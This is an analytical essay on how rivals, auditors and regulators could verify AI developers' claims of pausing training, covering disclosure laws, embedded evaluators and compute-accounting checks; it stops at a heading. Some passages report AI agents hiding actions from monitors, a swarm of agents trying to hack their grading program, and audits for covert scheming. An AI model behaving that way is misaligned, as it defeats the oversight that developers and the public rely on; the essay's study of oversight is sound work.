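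This is better than two companies publishing scores from two private tests, but Microsoft measured its own model, so its score confirms neither OpenAI's figures nor its own. Microsoft is also an unusual rival because, according to Exame, it owns shares in OpenAI, is OpenAI's main cloud partner and has a licence to its models and other intellectual property until 2032. Google or Anthropic would have less reason to expect such generous access, and more reason to doubt a result the two partners had agreed on.

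Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case. Other companies use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and the average error per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models read the same 4,000-byte file. One divides it into 1,000 tokens with an average error of 0.80, and the other into 1,250 tokens with an average error of 0.64. The second looks much better on average error per token, but both have a total error of 800, so they predicted the file equally well.

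Suleyman suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead. This measure converts the total error to bits and divides it by the size of the file in bytes, so both models in the example score about 0.29. It corrects for differences in tokenisers but not in training data, since a model trained mostly on code will still do better on a test of code.

Even OpenAI's own series may not be on a single scale. Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges its test text is small.

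### Progress that the score misses

A model's perplexity doesn't reflect everything a developer does after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During those years OpenAI developed its reasoning models, which were a large advance.

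A rival who had only the chart might have thought OpenAI was pausing from 2023 to late 2025. A developer could also agree to a perplexity limit, stop just short of it and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Perhaps for this reason, Pachocki proposed using other measurements as well, but he didn't name them.

The chart is no better as evidence about the 2026 pauses. It shows what OpenAI calls a steep acceleration that year, when the company announced several pauses. The August pauses concerned reinforcement learning, which the chart doesn't measure, so the acceleration doesn't contradict the announcements. But a rival worried about OpenAI's pretraining had more reason to worry after reading the post.

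Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. The disclosure is believable because a company has little motive to invent figures that alarm its rivals and help them judge its lead. But this makes the figures believable only as evidence of progress. If OpenAI published a disappointing score next year and attributed it to restraint, readers would not have the same reason to believe the company.

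### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describes how far outside evaluators took part.

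Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator may be able to see the missing material later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. It also gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state.

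The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also record the compute and time that training took, in technical documentation that the authorities can request but the public doesn't see. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes it poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

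Developers that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary if necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, and a rival can't learn anything about the next training run from that.

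None of these laws requires a developer to publish its training schedule. California requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish one for a model it hasn't begun to train. Anthropic need not disclose in the eventual report that it had planned to start training earlier.

SB 53 could still strengthen a restraint claim if a developer wrote its promise into its published framework. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. If Anthropic put its 14-day rule there, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking the rule. Anthropic could change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of that size, and the attorney general would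 first have to discover the breach.

### Reports on AI that does research

SB 53 also makes large developers assess the risks of using their own models internally. They send summaries of these assessments to California's emergency services office, normally every three months, and the public doesn't receive them. Outsiders learn about the use of AI in AI research mostly from what developers choose to tell them.

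Pachocki gave a short account of this kind in his post, attributing OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computers, and to a smaller extent to automation. He wrote that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thought it conceivable that AI would produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

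Such reports help a rival judge how much progress a developer gives up by pausing. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would lose about as much progress in a six-week pause as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before. But a developer that postpones a training run can let its models keep looking for better training methods. If they find one, the delayed run may produce a stronger model than the original run would have, and the company will have lost much less than six weeks of progress.

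The evidence behind these reports mostly stays private. METR's published report on Anthropic has redactions, and Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full version contains perplexity scores like OpenAI's. He has no inside information, but thinks METR would naturally have looked at such scores. If he is right, METR's staff have seen figures that would help a rival compare the two companies, while the rival has only METR's conclusion.

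### How developers have kept earlier promises

Readers who can't check a developer's current reports can at least look at whether it kept its earlier promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and openness, and others joined later. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched these commitments. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

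The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues could use only what companies had disclosed, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence of protection, though the weights may have been protected. Three years after those commitments, Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for postponing its pretraining, and outsiders still had little evidence to judge whether its security needed the extra weeks.

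Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to publish something, because they can see when a document is missing. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Google was so late with the model card (a short document that describes a model and its tests) and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had honoured its public commitments.

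A company can also rewrite a promise before breaking it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, and gave no company more than a C+. The institute's views may have made it grade harshly, but readers who have kept the old versions of the companies' policies can check the changes themselves.

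OpenAI's best-known promise about compute was harder to check. In July 2023, the company announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything near the promised amount.

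The promise was less exact than it sounded. One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team whether it would get an equal share each year or most of the total in the last one. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI hadn't yet missed a deadline when the team broke up. The words "to date" also tied the amount to OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would equal only 2% of it by the end. OpenAI published no record of how it divided its computing power, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

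### Transparency and well-placed trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the value of disclosure by itself. She wrote about public services and professions, but much of her argument carries over to companies. She thought people should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust others. Transparency reduces secrecy, but in her view deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and a person can publish a great deal and still deceive others. People who know the public will read their words may write more evasively. Readers can place their trust well only if they can question what they read and follow it up.

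The planner at the competing company would want to know which version of each model OpenAI tested for its chart, whether it left out a stronger one, and how it made sure that none of the test code was in the training data. On the last question, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A longer post with more charts might not help her. She would learn more from a short conversation with an engineer who had run the test and was free to answer.

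O'Neill's argument may undervalue disclosure, because somebody inside the company may know that a published figure is false even if the planner can't question it. OpenAI's staff could compare the 20% pledge with the computers they received, and some told a reporter about the difference. If the company had promised only to take safety seriously, the staff would have had much less to report. A perplexity limit could give them something equally definite to hold the company to, but OpenAI hasn't yet proposed a number.

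## What can auditors inside a developer establish?

A developer that won't let a rival question its engineers may let a third party do so and publish the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor also judges the company's practices against relevant standards. The approach follows financial auditing, where an accountant reads ledgers that shareholders never see and publishes an opinion they can rely on.

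### From private records to a public verdict

Suppose Anthropic asked an auditor to confirm that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model. They would first have to settle the scope. "Did Anthropic delay the run?" is too vague, so they would do better to ask whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November, whether that run had begun by the end of December, and whether a comparable run had taken its place. Checking for a replacement would take by far the most work, and Anthropic might prefer to leave it out.

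The auditor would then need to see the schedule as it stood before the decision and records of what each group of computers was doing, and to speak with the people who would have started the run. Brundage and colleagues say the information auditors receive should include compute allocation, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the scope of the audit.

With access, she could pick 20 dates at random and ask for the raw logs from those days, or ask an engineer what he was working on in the week when the run should have begun. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of just validating the ones a company has chosen. This matters for a pause because a developer that chooses which machines to show can pick idle ones.

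After the auditor drafts her findings, the company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Her report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The public may get a summary or a redacted version, while the full report goes to the company's board and in some cases a regulator.

A rival sees only the auditor's final report. "We found no sign that pretraining began before January" could come from an auditor who had gone through the records of every data centre, or from one who had talked to two managers. Unless the report states the audit's scope and what the auditor had access to, the rival can't tell which, or estimate how often such an auditor would clear a company that was racing.

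Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about Anthropic's delay might lapse as soon as the company rented another data centre.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own statements and examine more of the company.

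AAL-1 was the best existing practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. Auditors at this level depend heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. Their findings could support a claim that a model is too dangerous to sell, but would be little help with a training run that hasn't begun, because there is no system to examine.

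At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. It is probably the lowest one that suits Anthropic's pretraining delay or its 14-day rule, since both concern what the company does rather than how a model behaves. To check the delay, an auditor could compare the old schedule with the computing records, although the company would have produced both.

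AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings. A rival that suspects a hidden training run would want this assurance, because a cheating company would take most care to make its records look honest. But Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet, and asked for research and trials to make them so.

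The planner may not need AAL-4. If she thinks Anthropic would never forge its records but might well describe an ordinary gap between runs as a pause, an AAL-2 audit would resolve most of her doubt. She would need the higher levels if her company could not survive being wrong, or if the other company had lied before.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The speed of development is not on the list. However, their auditors would also check whether a company follows its own safety policies, so a developer could have a pause checked in an ordinary audit by writing it into those policies.

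### How much access is enough?

Developers and auditors argue mostly about access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access helps an auditor compared with more queries to the model or more computing capacity. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources. Access here means how far the auditor could look into the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer.

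The value of access depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and more computing capacity helped more than deeper access to the model's internals. For detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the hidden layers was crucial, but further access was not. For kinds of lies that the auditor had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but more computing capacity did.

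A rival has most reason to care about the remaining task, in which a developer tried to fool the auditor by reporting a model's answer to a different question than the auditor had asked. The auditor's access determined the result. An auditor who sees only what a cheating developer hands over would struggle to notice a substitution, and presumably the same would be true if the developer substituted training records.

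The comparison is loose, though, because Goyal and colleagues ran the substitution test on 1,500 small classifiers they had trained themselves, while the evidence for a pause is in schedules and logs, not in a model's layers. They suggest that other researchers could extend the method to documentation and logs. They also found that one resource can sometimes make up for another, which gives developers and auditors room to bargain. A developer that refuses to show how its model works might offer more time or data instead.

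### The promise of employee-like access

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

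In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also argued that companies should set voluntary standards together while legislators work on a law, and that this would go better if permanent evaluators verified what each company was doing. So he was offering evaluators partly as assurance for his rivals.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

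Both companies agreed to less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord names no common auditor or method. A company could satisfy this clause with an audit of its safeguards that did not check whether it had paused anything.

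### The evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture six days after Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would evaluate models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But many details were undecided, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

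METR's arrangement was much further along by mid-October. Six of its employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it could require narrow redactions. METR could publicly question these redactions without revealing what they covered.

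Most of this would help someone check a restraint claim. An evaluator with these rights could probably check the 14-day rule, and could publicly report a breach even if Anthropic objected. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

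Clubic adds that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets that it should not have to publish. A rival would want exactly these details. But METR could report that it had compared the schedule with the computing records and found that the delay was real, without disclosing any figures from either.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is in the highest tier and has employee-like access. When CNA reported on the tiers,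 the partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage.

Amodei had promised ongoing access, so it matters whether any evaluator with similar rights stayed on after METR's review ended in October.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. The table gives the terms that thezvi quotes or summarises. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves partway through training.

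| Assessor | Question | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, some staff |
| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring may follow | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
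| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they cover? | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Continuing, with findings published along the way | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

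None of the four questions covers whether OpenAI has paused anything. The blogger thezvi's main complaint is broader, that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Amodei's plan, checking this was the evaluators' main job. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, found METR's remit extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable start.

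METR's project comes closest to checking a claim of restraint, though perhaps unintentionally. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run so far, which may be the one OpenAI held back until 28 August. If so, the dates on the checkpoints should show whether training began after the hold ended. They wouldn't show what else OpenAI used its computers for that month, and checking dates isn't part of what METR has agreed to do, which is to look for misbehaviour.

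Apollo will assess a negative claim, that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. If the monitoring records show no attempts, there may have been none, or the monitors may have missed them. Apollo will therefore also assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Similarly, an auditor of a training pause would have to search the log of training runs for any that broke the pause, and check whether the log would have recorded such a run.

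Access to staff drew the sharpest objections. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose report the station carried, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

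Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a supposedly postponed run had been going for a week, Apollo would have to find the run in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. A careful reader would learn something from that, but much less than from the engineer's remark.

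OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Anthropic had said much the same about standards in September, so OpenAI's point about them is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave its assessors less access than METR already had at Anthropic a month before. The blogger also points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well have done what it promised under the accord.

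Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely matches what the assessors announced.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

An auditor with excellent access may still go easy on a company that could replace it. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. They argued that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment to it depend on what it finds.

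Of the evaluators, Faculty is the hardest to reconcile with these conditions. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long run. A fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings, but whether Faculty gets another contract might. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, a damaging report on those models would hurt Accenture too.

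METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to fund its work at Anthropic itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. A planner at OpenAI might share that worry, but METR has investigated OpenAI too, so she can compare how it treated the two companies.

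According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and thezvi thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust OpenAI.

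In all these arrangements, the developer chose its own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a body, like the one that oversees American accounting firms, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A rival that knew nothing about an auditor could then rely on that body's judgment.

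### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to the blogger thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified.

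The three researchers have criticised the November agreements, which they think make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Balesni's account fits a Reuters report from October, which CNA cites, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Still, people who have lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly, and OpenAI could have a legitimate complaint if staff gave outsiders secrets that the collaboration did not require. Whoever was right, an employee who sees this dispute and isn't sure which information counts as inappropriate will probably tell auditors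 less, making it harder for them to learn about a run that isn't in the records they were shown.

### What METR's access did and did not settle

METR has investigated OpenAI several times with different kinds of access. In June, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This access is enough to study what a model can do, but METR would have had to trust OpenAI's account of what else OpenAI was training. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published post.

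OpenAI gave METR much closer access to its systems between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The access was useful because OpenAI's staff might not have found these problems by themselves.

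OpenAI said that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A rival reading the summary in October would have known that the monitoring had been weak in July, but would have had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it had since improved.

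An auditor's presence supports only the claims she set out to test. The two researchers left a week before OpenAI announced its August training pauses. They may have been in the building when OpenAI decided on some of the pauses, but they had come to examine the monitoring system.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered a larger subject, but the investigators had less access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators still learned enough for Amodei to draw on their report when he described a swarm of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the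 program grading them.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

That weakness would matter more in an audit of a pause. Investigators who know that an attack took place can follow it from one message to the next, and a detail they miss may turn up again elsewhere. An auditor looking for a training run that may not exist has no known event to start from. If her AI agents overlook the one suspicious entry in a million lines of logs, she will report that she found nothing.

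At Anthropic, METR had more people, more time and better publication rights. Boise State Public Radio reported that, by mid-November, METR's report on the company's faster progress had made researchers more worried about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its successors by itself. METR published this unwelcome finding, which is some evidence that it would also have reported honestly on the delay if it had been studying that.

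### When rivals test each other

Auditors would be unnecessary if rivals could do the work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI's account that August, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results. OpenAI tested how a model handles conflicting instructions, whether users can trick it into breaking its rules, how often it makes things up, and whether it schemes against the people it works for.

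This arrangement avoids the problem of an auditor whom the company has picked and paid. Each set of testers worked for a competitor, knew the subject well and had strong reason to find faults. They may also have had some reason to soften their criticism, since the other company was testing their models at the same time. Other researchers could run similar tests while the models remained available.

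But the exercise covered only models the companies had already released. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published its results, so it must have been working on that model while Anthropic's engineers were testing its predecessors, or very soon after. The engineers could have learned everything about the older models without finding out that a better one was weeks away.

Testing unreleased models as well would narrow this gap but not close it. A rival that tests a model learns that the developer can build something at least that good. To verify a claim of restraint, the rival would need to know that the developer has built nothing better, and no number of tests on the models the developer hands over can establish that.

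## How could a developer prove that it is not training a model?

A developer has to account for every place where it could be training a model, because no single piece of evidence can show that it isn't training one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check one another's AI work, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, because showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't.

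One way round the problem is to count something that training uses up, such as computing power. Harack and colleagues reason that the more of a known supply a developer can account for, the less it has left for work it hasn't declared. This doesn't rule out training on a second, hidden supply. Training also uses electricity, data and algorithms, but these are harder to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space.

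Baker and colleagues' working paper for the research institute RAND breaks verification into separate checks. Applied to a training pause, they come to four steps:

1. The developer declares every large computing cluster that it owns or rents, and what each one did during the pause.
2. A verifier checks that the developer has no large clusters missing from the list.
3. She checks that the declared work really took place and that none of it breaks the promise.
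4. She checks that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the clusters could have done.

Baker and colleagues consider a verification scheme roughly as strong as its weakest check, so even a perfect log of the declared clusters proves little if there may be undeclared ones.

### What fits in the last 10%?

The developer in the earlier example has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. The developer's records show how 90% of those hours were used, mostly to serve customers, and a verifier confirms this. The remaining 21.6 million chip-hours are unexplained, and they equal the output of 10,000 chips running for the full 90 days.

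At 40% utilisation, the chips could have done about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the missing hours. This is three times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and about 60% of the lower estimate for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. Even at perfect utilisation, they could have done at most 7.8 × 10²⁵. So the developer has proved that it didn't carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, on these chips during the 90 days, but it hasn't proved that it trained nothing.

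The same percentage means something quite different for a larger company.

| Chips | Share of chip-hours accounted for | Operations possible in the rest, at 40% utilisation | At perfect utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 99% | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

A developer should therefore report the remainder both in operations and as a percentage. The remainder also builds up over time, so a 180-day pause with the same gaps would leave room for a run twice as large. Much of the remainder may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle between jobs, but the verifier can't assume that.

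This kind of accounting is good at ruling out large runs but bad at showing that a run hasn't begun, because a run that started yesterday has used almost no compute. Anthropic's claim that it would not start pretraining until January is therefore harder to check than a promise to do no run of more than 10²⁵ operations before then.

### Finding the clusters

Nobody can yet carry out all four steps to the standard that hostile states would want. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. Some methods are much closer to use than others.

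On-site inspection could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would visit each data centre on the developer's list, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This would establish where the declared chips are, but not what they are being used for or whether the developer has others.

The paper recommends finding undeclared chips by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, while searching for data centres could be harder because a developer may be able to spread one training run over several of them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction, though this is harder to arrange for chips already sold. Satellite images, suppliers' documents and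 financial audits can help, but none is enough alone.

Financial audits may be more useful against a company than against a state. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, so 10,000 of these chips would cost $300 million. A listed company would find it hard to keep a purchase that large out of its accounts.

### Re-running the records

Once the verifier has the list, she needs to know that the declared work was real. For a training job, the developer gives her the code, the data and the saved checkpoints. She picks two successive checkpoints at random, trains the model from the earlier one, and sees whether she gets approximately the later one. For chips that served customers, she can re-run a random sample of the customers' requests.

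The results may not match exactly even if the developer is honest, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. The verifier has to know how large these differences can be. She also needs a computer that both sides trust, since she will handle the developer's model and perhaps its customers' data. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments with these tests, and nobody has proved that the tests would catch every false record.

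A match is good evidence that the developer did the declared work, but it doesn't show how many chip-hours the work took. The 90% in the example depends on that number. If the developer overstated it, the true remainder would be larger, so the verifier needs her own estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done each job.

### Watching the network and the power

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. A network tap is a device that records a sample of this traffic. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared jobs should have produced. With good enough taps, the verifier could confirm that the declared jobs ran and rule out other large jobs on the same machines.

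Taps that capture all the traffic would require changes to hardware close to the chips, and the makers of that hardware keep its details secret. Taps further away are easier to install but capture less. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, although they admit that many questions about cost and difficulty at scale remain open. Baker and colleagues emphasize the engineering problems more.

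Power meters are simpler, and can show when chips were active and whether they drew more power than the declared jobs should need. But power is only a rough guide to computation, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. The verifier has to model each job to convert a reading into a number of operations, and her answer will have a margin of error. In the example, an error of a few percentage points could decide whether she can rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations. Putting a meter on every chip would reduce the error, but might take millions of meters across the industry.

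Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the developer's code, and existing technology would probably need only minor changes.

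This could suit a training pause well. The developer could keep serving customers from these groups, and the verifier would not need to know what each chip was doing. A group could still train a small model, but 128 of the chips in the example, running at 40% utilisation, could do only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. The limit would have to stay in place throughout the pause, and the verifier would learn nothing from it about chips outside the groups.

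### Hardware that keeps its own record

A chip could also help to prove how its owner has used it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would have access to the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and could sign statements about them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key.

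Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into one statement without revealing the details. Petrie and colleagues give the example of certifying that nobody has ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. A paused developer wants to make almost exactly this claim. The processors could also enforce a promise, for example by blocking large training jobs that don't have a licence.

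Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may be less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Even a perfect device would cover only the chips that had one, so a verifier would still have to look for chips without it.

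### Proving a fact without revealing the data

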